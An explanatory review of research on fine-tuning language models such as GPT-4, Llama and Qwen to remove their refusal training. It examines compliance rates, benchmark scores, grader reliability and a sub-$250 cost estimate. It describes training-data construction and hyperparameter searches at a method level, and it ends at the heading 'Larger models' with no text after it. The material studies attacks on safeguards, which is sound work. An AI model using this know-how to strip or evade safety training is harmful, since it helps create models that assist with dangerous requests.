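# Removing a model's safety training by fine-tuning: whether its abilities survive, and why weaker models can write the training data

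## Refusals, fine-tuning and the claim to be tested

Safeguard removal means altering a language model so that it no longer refuses requests that its developer trained it to refuse. This changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. One method is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) used fine-tuning to remove the safeguards from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They reported that it lost almost none of its ability, even though a weaker model had written the training examples. They wrote that removing the protections "does not decrease usefulness on non-censored outputs", meaning on tasks that GPT-4 had never refused.

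If fine-tuning on mediocre examples can remove a model's refusals without weakening its abilities, a person who can fine-tune a leading model can turn it into an equally capable one that refuses nothing. If removing the refusals also weakens the model, the result is closer to the weaker uncensored models that were already available, and the added danger is smaller.

### How a model comes to refuse

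A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers split a very large body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. The model acquires most of its knowledge of chemistry, French or Python during this stage, called pretraining, because that knowledge improves its predictions.

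The resulting model is not yet an assistant, and may well respond to a question with three more questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following instructions. To address this, they fine-tuned the older model GPT-3 at OpenAI to produce InstructGPT. Contractors wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Lastly, the model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last stage is reinforcement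 learning from human feedback, the RLHF in the title of the GPT-4 paper.

InstructGPT's training also lowered its scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing pretraining text back into the training. So training that aims only at behaviour can reduce ability. The question here is whether training that removes refusals does too.

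Refusal training uses the same method, but some of the examples pair requests that the developer judges harmful with responses that decline them. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's traditional version trained models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the prompt. As a result, OpenAI's model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting fireworks material but refused a blunter request for the same facts, which shows that refusal training had not removed the knowledge.

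OpenAI changed the training target for GPT-5. Each answer to a safety-related prompt gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h* × *s*. An answer with a safety score of 0 therefore gets no reward however helpful it is, while a safe partial answer can get more than a bare apology. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research in the same direction. As a result, refusal is less of a yes-or-no matter than it was in 2023. A current model may answer part of a question, and removing its safeguards may mean getting it to answer the rest.

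Users also meet filters, which are separate programs that read the request or the answer and can block it. *Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) distinguishes filters, which can stop or rewrite an output without changing the model's computation, from safety training, which changes what the model is likely to produce. Fine-tuning changes only the model, so any filter the provider runs outside it stays in place. A person who runs a downloaded model at home has no such filter unless they install one.

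### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning repeats the pretraining procedure on a small scale. Each example is a prompt *x* with a response *y*, and training adjusts the weights to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the summed log-probability of each token of the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Nothing in that expression depends on whether *y* is a good answer. The weights move towards whatever the examples contain, which is why it matters who wrote them.

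In full fine-tuning every weight may move. For a large model this takes a lot of memory, and the outcome is a second complete copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. A model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W*₀ frozen, trains two thin matrices *B* and *A*, and adds their product:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

A matrix of the size found in GPT-3, with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, holds about 151 million numbers. With a rank of 4, *B* has four columns and *A* has four rows, and together they hold about 98,000 numbers. *B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. With GPT-3, the file that records the change shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better on the tests that Hu and colleagues ran. After training, one can permanently add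 *BA* to *W*₀, which leaves an ordinary model of the original size.

Defences against harmful fine-tuning depend on who holds the weights. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, and the provider runs the training on its own machines and keeps the weights. When Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 this way, they could only supply the examples and set the number of passes over them. The provider can read the data, test the altered model and close the account. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone may download, can do none of this. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that the developer cannot enforce a defence during fine-tuning or repair the model later, so any protection has to be in the weights before release.

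### Four claims in one

The idea that safeguard removal is nearly free runs together four claims about a target model (the one that loses its refusals) and a generator model (the one that writes the responses for its training):

1. The refusals disappear.
2. The target model keeps its ability on ordinary tasks, those it never refused.
3. On the tasks it used to refuse, it performs as well as it would have done had it never learned to refuse.
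4. A generator model weaker than the target is good enough.

People often take evidence for one of these as evidence for the rest. Zhan and colleagues' sentence about "non-censored outputs" concerns ordinary tasks, but a person bent on misuse cares about tasks that a safety-trained model would refuse.

A fine-tuned model can keep its general abilities and still do poorly on the subject it used to refuse. Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer trains a model to decline all questions about beekeeping. Someone then fine-tunes it on a few hundred beekeeping answers from a weaker model, most of them short and some vague. The model now answers, and its scores in law and algebra are unchanged, since the new examples had nothing to do with either. But its answers about bees may well be short and vague too, because training made such answers more probable. With invented numbers, a sister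 model that never learned to refuse might get 80 out of 100 in a beekeeper's exam and the altered model 50, while both get 75 on a general test with no questions about bees, so a researcher who looked only at the general test would report no loss.

Alternatively, the examples may have taught the model only that it should answer such questions. It would then use what it had learned about bees in pretraining and score 80, like the sister model. Researchers call this elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the model already has rather than teaching it a new one. The beekeeper's exam can distinguish the two outcomes if there is a sister model to compare with, but the general test cannot. For real refusals, the closest equivalent to the sister model is a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, and developers seldom give outsiders access to one.

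Isaac and Gervais set rules of this kind for security tasks. If refusals fall but success on the tasks doesn't change, a researcher may claim only that refusals fell. They may call the removal useful only if success rises and general ability doesn't fall. Their own results also show how easily teaching a model new skills can be mistaken for eliciting abilities it already had. Three small Qwen models (open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba) refused 17% of a set of legitimate security tasks and scored 0.46 on average, out of a possible 1. After LoRA training on 240 examples of such tasks, they refused none and scored 0.87. Turning every refusal into a perfect answer would have raised the score by at most 0.17, but it rose by 0.41, so most of the gain must have come from learning the tasks, or perhaps just the form of answer that the scoring rules expected. The study used only 30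 security prompts and no model above 3 billion parameters, so the exact figures aren't very reliable, but the same calculation is worth repeating for any study that reports a large gain after refusals vanish.

### Measuring ability and harmfulness

Ability on ordinary tasks is usually measured with a multiple-choice benchmark, scored as the percentage of right answers. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, with four options each, so blind guessing earns 25%. By 2024 it no longer distinguished the best models. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, found that most of them scored between 86% and 87%, and their reviewers found hundreds of questions with wrong answer keys or other faults. Their replacement has 12,032 questions in 14 fields, with up to ten options each and more problems that take several steps of reasoning. GPT-4o led GPT-4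 Turbo by one point on the old test and by nine on the new one. Losses of ability matter here as much as differences between models, and a test that is too easy for a model may fail to show that it has got worse.

Hossain and colleagues checked how well MMLU-Pro can stand in for tests of other abilities in tampered models. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by a tenth or more, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by a tenth or more in 79–89% of cases. This is useful, but it doesn't show that other abilities hold steady whenever the MMLU-Pro score does.

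For refused tasks researchers need a grade for the answers themselves. The crudest method searches the text for phrases of refusal and counts everything else as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a better one, with 313 forbidden prompts in six categories and a language model as grader. The grader decides whether the model refused, and rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

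$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

An answer with ratings of 4 and 5 scores (0.75 + 1)/2, or about 0.88. A refusal scores 0, as does a response that complies but is gibberish. On 1,361 responses, these scores differed from the median score of five human labellers by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.58 for searching for refusal phrases.

Two features of StrongREJECT limit what it can show about the third claim. Its scoring formula has no term for correctness, and a wrong answer can be both specific and convincing. Souly and colleagues also deliberately chose prompts that a moderately capable model could answer, and that a person with an internet connection could answer well within an hour. That was sensible, since nobody learns anything dangerous from the published results, but it means that a strong model that has lost a third of its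 skill may still get nearly full marks.

The measured success rate can also depend mostly on the grader. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested prompts written to get round refusals. One family of prompts, based on translation, succeeded in 96.0% of cases when graded by phrase matching, but in only 2.7% when a language model graded the answers by the StrongREJECT criteria. Of 50 answers they examined from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. They did not check the language model's grades against human ones, so 2.7% can't be taken as the true rate either, but figures from the two grading methods are not comparable.

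### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In a fair before-and-after comparison, the only difference between the two runs is the safeguard removal. Even the wording of the instructions can affect scores. When Wang and colleagues tried 24 phrasings with no change to the model, scores moved by 4–5% on MMLU and about 2% on MMLU-Pro. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) specifies other MMLU-Pro settings that would also need to stay the same: five worked examples, always choosing the likeliest next token, a cap on length, and a program that tries one pattern after another to find the chosen letter. Wang and colleagues' own program picks an option at random when it finds no letter, so a model that no longer ends with "the answer is (C)" can lose marks for questions it got right. Hossain and colleagues found this problem in a model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. It scored 27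 points below the original, and 8 of those points were lost because it ignored the answer format.

The chance of getting a harmful answer also depends on the number of attempts. If 1% of a model's answers to a request are harmful, 90 independent tries will produce at least one harmful answer about 60% of the time, since 1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues put each of 50 harmful requests to an unaltered Llama 2 model 100 times. For half of the requests, at least one answer passed the StrongREJECT criteria. An altered model given many tries is therefore likely to look worse than the original given one, even if the alteration had no effect.

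Any further training can shift a model's scores, so careful researchers also fine-tune a copy on harmless examples and compare it with the model whose safety training was removed. When Isaac and Gervais did this, the score of the copy trained on harmless examples rose from 0.74 to 0.88 on general tasks. Without that control, researchers could attribute the same rise to the loss of refusals. The original model may also have refused some of the test questions, which would lower its score before fine-tuning and make a later gain look like new ability.

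Small samples make all of these results less precise. Hossain and colleagues used 560 of the MMLU-Pro questions, and for a model that gets 45% of them right, the margin of error on a single score is about 4 points either way. Testing both versions of the model on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but a loss of a point or two would still be hard to detect.

Lastly, researchers have to decide which fine-tuned model to report. Hossain and colleagues tried dozens of combinations of settings for each model. When they picked only for the highest StrongREJECT score, the selected version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning complied with harmful requests but had dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, leaving it too impaired to be of much use. They therefore kept only versions that had lost no more than a tenth of their original MMLU-Pro score. This rule is reasonable, but it guarantees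 that any model they report has kept most of its MMLU-Pro score. Selecting this way can show that fine-tuning can produce a model that is both compliant and capable, but not how much ability a model would lose in a typical attempt.

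## The 2023 experiment on GPT-4

While Zhan and colleagues were studying GPT-4, other groups were showing that fine-tuning could remove the refusals of GPT-3.5 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4 was a more important case because it was much more capable, and one might have expected its safeguards to be stronger too. The team, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Stanford, tested it as part of a red-teaming effort with OpenAI, an authorised search for weaknesses. OpenAI did not yet offer GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public. The paper first appeared in November 2023, and the final version appeared in 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

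### The training examples

The team started with 598 prompts that a safety-trained model should refuse. Three undergraduate assistants read OpenAI's usage policy and wrote 78 requests that broke its rules. The other 520 prompts came from another research group's published collection. The team randomly set aside 59 prompts for testing and gave the remaining 539 to the generator model, an uncensored version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B.

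One of the researchers read the weaker model's 539 responses and threw out more than a third because they didn't answer the request, which left 340. The researcher checked only whether a response complied, not whether it was accurate or well written, so the filtering would have done little to raise the quality of the examples.

The 340 prompt-response pairs totaled 87,743 tokens, or about 258 per pair, so a typical answer was a paragraph or two. The training set was far smaller than the one OpenAI used for just the first stage of InstructGPT's training.

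### How often the altered model complied

The original GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 4 of the 59 test prompts (6.8%), as did GPT-3.5. After fine-tuning, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 56 of them (94.9%). One researcher collected the answers and another graded them blind. An answer counted as harmful if it supplied what the prompt asked for, even if it also urged the user not to go ahead.

The four prompts that the original models answered were mild requests for tax advice, an article promoting gambling, and emails advertising payday loans and a multi-level marketing scheme. Zhan and colleagues conceded that three of the four may not have broken OpenAI's rules, so GPT-4 had refused nearly every prompt that clearly did.

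The test used only 59 prompts, but the change was so large that the small sample hardly matters. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 98% for 56 out of 59 (94.9%), and from about 3% to 16% for 4 out of 59. These intervals don't account for the fact that the test prompts came from the same two sources as the training prompts. The 94.9% rate therefore applies to requests much like those in the training examples, and the rate for other kinds of request could be different.

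In an appendix, the team repeated the fine-tuning with random subsets of the 340 examples. Even a tenth of them, about 30, brought the rate of harmful answers close to 100%, although more of those answers included some discouragement. The team published no benchmark scores for these smaller runs. Comparing a model trained on 30 of Llama's answers with one trained on all 340 would have given some idea of whether the amount of mediocre text a model imitates affects its ability.

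### The benchmark scores

The team tested both models on five public benchmarks before and after fine-tuning to see whether it had reduced their abilities. MMLU is the general-knowledge test described earlier. AGIEval uses questions from human exams such as the American SAT and LSAT and the Chinese Gaokao. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems. Each WinoGrande question is a sentence with a blank and two options for filling it, and choosing correctly is supposed to take common sense. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions.

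The last column of the table is a calculation from their scores. It gives the share of GPT-4's lead over the original GPT-3.5 that was left after fine-tuning:

$$\text{share of lead kept} = \frac{\text{GPT-4 after} - \text{GPT-3.5 before}}{\text{GPT-4 before} - \text{GPT-3.5 before}}.$$

| Test | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Share of lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
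| MMLU | 0.820 | 0.813 | 0.690 | 0.687 | 95% |
| GSM8K | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 94% |
| WinoGrande | 0.851 | 0.821 | 0.549 | 0.552 | 90% |
| AGIEval | 0.533 | 0.514 | 0.392 | 0.397 | 87% |
| TruthfulQA (informativeness only) | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.998 | not meaningful |

This appears to be good support for the claim about ordinary tasks. Fine-tuned GPT-4 remained far better than GPT-3.5 on four of the five tests. But "does not decrease usefulness" is slightly too strong, because GPT-4's score fell by 0.7 to 3 points on all four tests that measure correct answers. It improved only on TruthfulQA.

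The share of its lead that GPT-4 kept also depends heavily on which model it is compared with. An uncensored version of Llama 2 wrote the training examples, not GPT-3.5, and Zhan and colleagues never tested that version. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) lists a published WinoGrande score of 80.2% for the ordinary Llama 2 70B, which is much nearer to GPT-4's 85.1% than GPT-3.5's 54.9% is. Compared with that 80.2%, fine-tuned GPT-4 kept only 39% of its lead. The 39% isn't a reliable estimate, because different teams measured the two models in different ways and the uncensored version may have scored differently. Still, the 90% in the table can't be read as the share of its lead over the generator model that GPT-4 kept.

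### Whether the falls are larger than chance

The three-point drop on WinoGrande is the largest in the table. Zhan and colleagues don't state how many questions they used. Researchers normally report results on the validation set of 1,267 questions, because the answers to the test set are private, as Gevers and colleagues explain. If the team did the same, GPT-4 got about 38 fewer questions right after fine-tuning. Treating the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

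$$\sqrt{\frac{0.851 \times 0.149}{1267} + \frac{0.821 \times 0.179}{1267}} \approx 0.015,$$

so the drop is about two standard errors, just past the usual threshold for significance.

That calculation is too cautious, since both versions answered the same questions and presumably agreed on most of them. If they differed on 150, for example, chance would very rarely produce a net loss of 38. So the fall is probably real if the assumed number of questions is right. If the test instead used a random sample of 300 questions, a three-point drop could easily be noise.

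The two-point drop on GSM8K is much weaker evidence. The test set has about 1,300 problems, according to *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024). If the runs were independent and used all of them, a two-point difference would be about one standard error. The GSM8K scores also have two decimal places, while the others have three. This may just be rounding, but it would also fit a sample of 100 problems, in which case the drop would be two problems.

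The four falls average 1.9 points, and together they are somewhat more persuasive than any one of them. If fine-tuning had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would fall one time in sixteen. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's scores rose slightly on three of the same tests and fell by 0.3 points on the other.

One possible explanation for this difference is that imitating Llama's answers made GPT-4 worse because it was the better model, but did not hurt GPT-3.5 because it was closer to Llama's level. Another is that GPT-3.5 scored so low on GSM8K and WinoGrande before fine-tuning that its scores had little room to fall. It is also unclear whether GPT-3.5 lost its refusals to the same extent, because Zhan and colleagues give no rate of harmful answers for the fine-tuned model.

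The study can't show which explanation is right. The team did not fine-tune a copy of GPT-4 on harmless examples, so the loss might come from fine-tuning of any kind. They also acknowledged that they had not compared training data from different generator models. Testing whether a weak generator reduces the target's abilities would have required fine-tuning a second copy of GPT-4 on the same prompts with better answers. The experiment shows that Llama's answers were good enough to remove the refusals with a small loss on these tests, but not whether better answers would have made a difference.

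### Two tests that measure less than they seem to

A score of 0.37 on GSM8K is surprisingly low for GPT-4. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) got 90.9% from GPT-4 on the same test when it wrote out its working, and 43.8% when they told it to give only the answer. The later GPT-4o shows the same pattern in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), scoring 95.8% with written steps and 58.8% without. Zhan and colleagues don't describe how they asked the questions, but 0.37 is roughly the score to expect if GPT-4 had to answer without showing its working.

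This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 scored 0.02. Deng and colleagues got 28.1% without any written steps from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. *To CoT or not to CoT?* reports 6.9% without steps even for Llama 2 7B, a far smaller model. Such a low score for GPT-3.5 suggests that something else went wrong. Perhaps the scoring program failed to recognise answers in the form that GPT-3.5 gave them.

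Either way, the test probably didn't measure whether the model can still work through a problem in several steps, which is what a user would care about. Fine-tuning on short answers could plausibly damage that ability by making the model less inclined to write out its reasoning, and a test that never allowed written reasoning would miss the damage. The 94% figure for the lead on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that the model's abilities survived.

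The AGIEval scores look sounder. In *AGIEval* (2023), the paper that introduced the test, GPT-4 averaged 59.2% and ChatGPT 44.4% when the prompt included worked examples. Zhan and colleagues' baselines are 5 or 6 points lower for both models, but the gap between the two is almost the same, at 14.1 points instead of 14.8. Fine-tuned GPT-4 kept a smaller share of its lead on this test than on any of the others.

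The team used TruthfulQA in a way that reveals almost nothing about ability. The test normally has two scores, one for whether an answer is true and one for whether it is informative. Zhan and colleagues reported only the second, saying they did not expect their models to be truthful. But an informative answer can be false. Under the rater instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), the false claim that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck is informative, while "no comment" is not.

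False but informative answers are also very common on this test. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), which introduced it, at least half of the four models compared gave such an answer on more than 80% of the questions. A model that became more willing to answer but no better informed would therefore score higher on informativeness. After fine-tuning, GPT-4's informativeness score rose from 0.985 to 0.996 and GPT-3.5's from 0.956 to 0.998. This is more evidence that fine-tuning made the models more willing to answer, but it shouldn't count as evidence that they remained useful. The truthfulness score, which might have revealed a loss, is missing.

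### Harder requests

Zhan and colleagues also wrote 16 prompts that called for more complex and potentially more dangerous answers than the original 59. The fine-tuned GPT-4 answered 10 of them directly. It refused the other 6 at first but answered them over longer conversations, while the original GPT-4 still refused.

They presented the 10 successes as a sign that the effect extended beyond the training examples, which is fair, since those examples were mostly generic. But 10 out of 16 is well below 56 out of 59 (95%). Even with so few prompts, the 95% interval for the lower rate is about 39% to 82%. They also wrote that on requests unlike the training data, fine-tuned models "tend to refuse to produce useful outputs". So some of the refusal training survived and mattered most on the more dangerous requests, although a persistent user could get past it.

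These harder prompts are the closest the experiment comes to testing ability on refused tasks. Two of them concerned weapons, and the team reported that open-source models struggled with one of these. If so, GPT-4's answer probably drew on its pretraining rather than on Llama's examples, and the fine-tuning elicited an ability that Llama lacked.

That would be an important result, but the evidence for it is anecdotal. The team called the answers useful without reporting any check of their accuracy, and had no helpful-only GPT-4 for comparison. The results on the 59 ordinary test prompts have the same weakness, because the graders judged whether each answer was harmful, not how it compared with the best GPT-4 could do.

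### The cost estimate

Zhan and colleagues put the cost of repeating their work at less than $245, of which $180 was for the training data. They did not itemise the $180 completely, but their unit prices account for it:

- **Prompts, $135.** The assistants took about an hour to write their prompts, at $17 an hour, and the team scaled this up to cover the prompts that they had borrowed.
- **Responses, about $2.** This pays for some 20 minutes on a rented processor, if the discarded responses were about as long as the others.
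- **Filtering, about $43.** An outside service would have charged 8 cents for each of the 539 responses.

The rest of the cost was for fine-tuning. OpenAI had no public price for fine-tuning GPT-4, so the team estimated one. Generating text with GPT-4 cost 30 times as much as with GPT-3.5, so they multiplied the GPT-3.5 training price of $0.008 per thousand tokens by 30 to get $0.24. (The final version of the paper lists the GPT-3.5 price as $0.080, evidently a misprint, since the earlier version by Zhan and colleagues has $0.0080 and only that fits the totals.) At that rate, one pass over 87,743 tokens costs $21.06. The team's figure of $63.18 is three times that, so they must have assumed three passes, though they don't say so. Adding the $180 gives a total of $243.18.

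Even if fine-tuning GPT-4 had cost ten times the assumed price, the total would have been only about $810. The figure for prompts, the largest item, is arguably too high, since 520 of them were already public and cost the team nothing. Counting only the assistants' $17 for prompts lowers the total to about $125. The estimate covers a single successful run and leaves out failed attempts, testing of the altered model, and the time of the researchers who designed the experiment. Access to GPT-4 fine-tuning, which OpenAI controlled, was a bigger obstacle in 2023 than money.

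### OpenAI's response

Zhan and colleagues disclosed the results to OpenAI, which introduced some mitigations. When they ran their procedure again, they found that OpenAI was now filtering out certain harmful prompts, an early example of the screening that providers apply to fine-tuning. They wrote that this made removing the safeguards more difficult, but their own 340 training examples still passed the filter.

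## Benchmark scores before and after safeguard removal

Zhan and colleagues couldn't investigate much further why GPT-4's benchmark scores fell slightly, because they didn't have its weights. With an open-weight model, researchers can remove the refusals many times with different settings and test every version. Most of the evidence on whether ordinary abilities survive comes from such experiments.

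### The first open-weight results

Two such studies appeared in October 2023, a month before the GPT-4 paper. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models from five organisations, each with about 7 or 13 billion parameters, and 100 examples were enough to make the models answer harmful questions. The 200 test questions came from three categories of harm left out of the training examples, so the effect must have spread beyond the subjects covered in training.

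GPT-4 wrote the training questions, and text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model, wrote the answers. Yang and colleagues expected machine-written answers to do little damage to a model's abilities because such text is very predictable. Presumably they meant that a model can learn to imitate it with only small changes to its weights. They gave this as a reason for choosing this data, not as a finding.

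Yang and colleagues then ran a broader set of tests than Zhan and colleagues did. They used six standard benchmarks covering general knowledge, maths, reasoning, reading comprehension, physical common sense and questions in 11 languages. They also had GPT-4 compare the original and altered models' answers to 780 ordinary requests from four collections. They concluded that the altered models had remained helpful. The comparison of written answers is especially useful because multiple-choice benchmarks don't test whether a model still writes well.

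The other study, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023), used a larger model, which was then the most capable open-weight model. The original refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the fine-tuned version refused 5. A program searched the answers for refusal phrases, and a person read all of the fine-tuned model's answers to catch refusals the program missed. Neither check measured the quality of the answers.

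The model's score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. These gains don't show improvement, because the scores are rounded to two decimal places and each true gain could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.02. But the results make a large loss on either test very unlikely. The model is the same size as the one that wrote Zhan and colleagues' training data.

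### A comparison with harmless fine-tuning

None of these results separates the effect of losing refusals from the effect of fine-tuning in general. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide a rough comparison in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned three models on 100 harmful examples, and separate copies on harmless maths problems and on harmless database queries. These runs used no defence and served as a baseline for testing the one they were developing for hosted fine-tuning.

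Fine-tuning on the harmful examples removed nearly all refusals. The share of malicious requests that the models answered harmfully rose from 1.5% to 95.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 23.6% to 98.5% for Mistral 7B, and from 12.1% to 98.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers on the two general tests.

| Model | Test | Original | After harmful examples | After maths | After database queries |
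|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 68.5 | 68.1 | 69.2 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 44.3 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 44.5 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 61.5 | 61.5 | 62.8 | 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU-Pro | 30.8 | 30.5 | 32.0 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 74.2 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

Five of the six scores fell after harmful fine-tuning and the sixth didn't change. No score fell by more than 0.4 points, and any single drop could be due to chance. Harmless fine-tuning raised every score. The models trained on harmful examples scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower than the copies trained on database queries and 1.1 to 2 points lower than the copies trained on maths.

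That difference shouldn't be attributed to the loss of refusals. The maths set had over 7,000 problems with worked solutions, which may have helped the models on a reasoning test, while the harmful set had only 100 examples. The copies trained on harmless data also lost some of their refusals. After training on database queries, Llama answered 28.5% of the malicious requests harmfully, yet its general scores rose slightly. A model can therefore lose a good part of its refusals without getting worse at ordinary questions.

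These figures are valuable because Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings throughout and did not pick the versions with the best general scores, but their measures of harmfulness warrant a little caution. Besides the rates above, which came from an automatic classifier, they report GPT-4's average harmfulness score on a scale of 1 to 5. For all three models, before and after harmful fine-tuning, that average equals one plus four times the classifier's rate, to two decimal places. This would happen if GPT-4 gave every answer either a 1 or a 5 and found exactly the same share harmful as the classifier did. Two separate graders rarely agree so closely, so the GPT-4 scores add little support to the classifier's rates.

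Whether fine-tuning appears to raise or lower a model's scores can depend on the comparison. In Isaac and Gervais's experiment with three small Qwen models, fine-tuning meant to suppress refusals raised the average general score from 0.74 to 0.80, but copies trained only on harmless general examples scored 0.88. Copies trained on both sets of examples scored 0.86, which suggests that most of the 8-point gap came from a lack of general examples in the training data, and that an attacker could close it by adding some. With only 20 general prompts per model, however, a 2-point difference is about one answer across all three models.

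### A search for models that comply and still score well

Hossain and colleagues' *TamperBench*, the largest of these studies, applied nine kinds of alteration to each of 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Eight of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, six from Llama 3, and two from Mistral. The other five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

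Two of the nine methods fine-tuned the model on harmless examples, to test whether a well-meaning user might weaken its refusals by accident. Six used harmful examples: full fine-tuning, LoRA, fine-tuning in French, and three variants that added a fixed wording or framing to each example. The ninth altered the model's internal representation of a prompt while it ran, without changing the weights.

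Hossain and colleagues used a search program to try 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model with eight of the nine fine-tuning methods, for 6,720 training runs in all. From each set of 40, they discarded every version whose MMLU-Pro score had dropped by more than a tenth and reported the remaining version with the highest StrongREJECT score. They tried only one combination for the ninth method because it took seven or eight times the computing resources to run.

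Every model had at least one altered version that scored above 0.74 out of 1 on StrongREJECT. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Removing refusals doesn't depend on one special technique. The most effective method, one of the three that added a framing, averaged 0.84 across all 21 models, while plain full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and LoRA averaged 0.81.

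The exact scores depend on the grader. GPT-4o mini marked the answers in the main results. When a small model trained for grading marked them instead, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B's average across the harmful methods fell from 0.85 to 0.76. Eight of the 21 models were base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Fine-tuning may have done as much to teach these models to answer questions at all as to remove refusals. When Hossain and colleagues read ten responses from the base version of Llama 3 1B, nine only continued the user's text and the tenth was incoherent.

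The limit described earlier guaranteed that the reported models had kept most of their MMLU-Pro score. If 39 of the 40 versions of a model had lost half their ability and one had lost none, the published result would be the same as if all 40 had lost none.

The limit also allows more than a negligible loss. A tenth of Qwen3-8B's original 59% is almost 6 points, and every fall in the GPT-4 study was proportionally smaller than a tenth. The test used only 560 questions, so a version that had really lost somewhat more than a tenth could have passed by luck.

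Hossain and colleagues also tried a looser limit, allowing losses of up to a fifth. Harmfulness scores rose further, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The most compliant versions of those two models had therefore lost between a tenth and a fifth of their benchmark score, so an attacker would have had to give up some ability to get the most compliance.

With no limit, the search selected the version of Qwen3-8B mentioned earlier, whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Guessing would score about 10%, so this model had lost more than four-fifths of its margin over guessing.

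Another analysis by Hossain and colleagues gives some idea of how common large losses are. To compare different measures of ability, they used 48 pairings of a model with a method of altering it. The MMLU-Pro score fell by at least a tenth in 28 of them. The limit can't have applied to this sample, because it would have excluded those 28. The sample wasn't meant to represent what real attackers do, and many of the losses may reflect needlessly heavy training. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that removing safeguards barely reduces a model's abilities.

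In the same sample, models with larger increases in harmfulness tended to lose more ability, but the relationship was loose, with a rank correlation of −0.39 (−1 would be a perfect match). The damage probably depends on how the training is done, since heavy training on a narrow set of examples can overwrite other things the model learned, whether or not the examples are harmful. If losing refusals itself damaged a model, we would expect a closer relationship, and Zhang and colleagues' models would be unlikely to have lost nearly all their refusals while their scores fell by less than half a point.

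It is reasonable to judge the danger of a model's release by the best of 40 versions, because a person who holds the weights can make several versions, run a public benchmark on each and keep the best one. Someone who makes a single attempt and never tests the result may well end up with a worse model.

### Larger models

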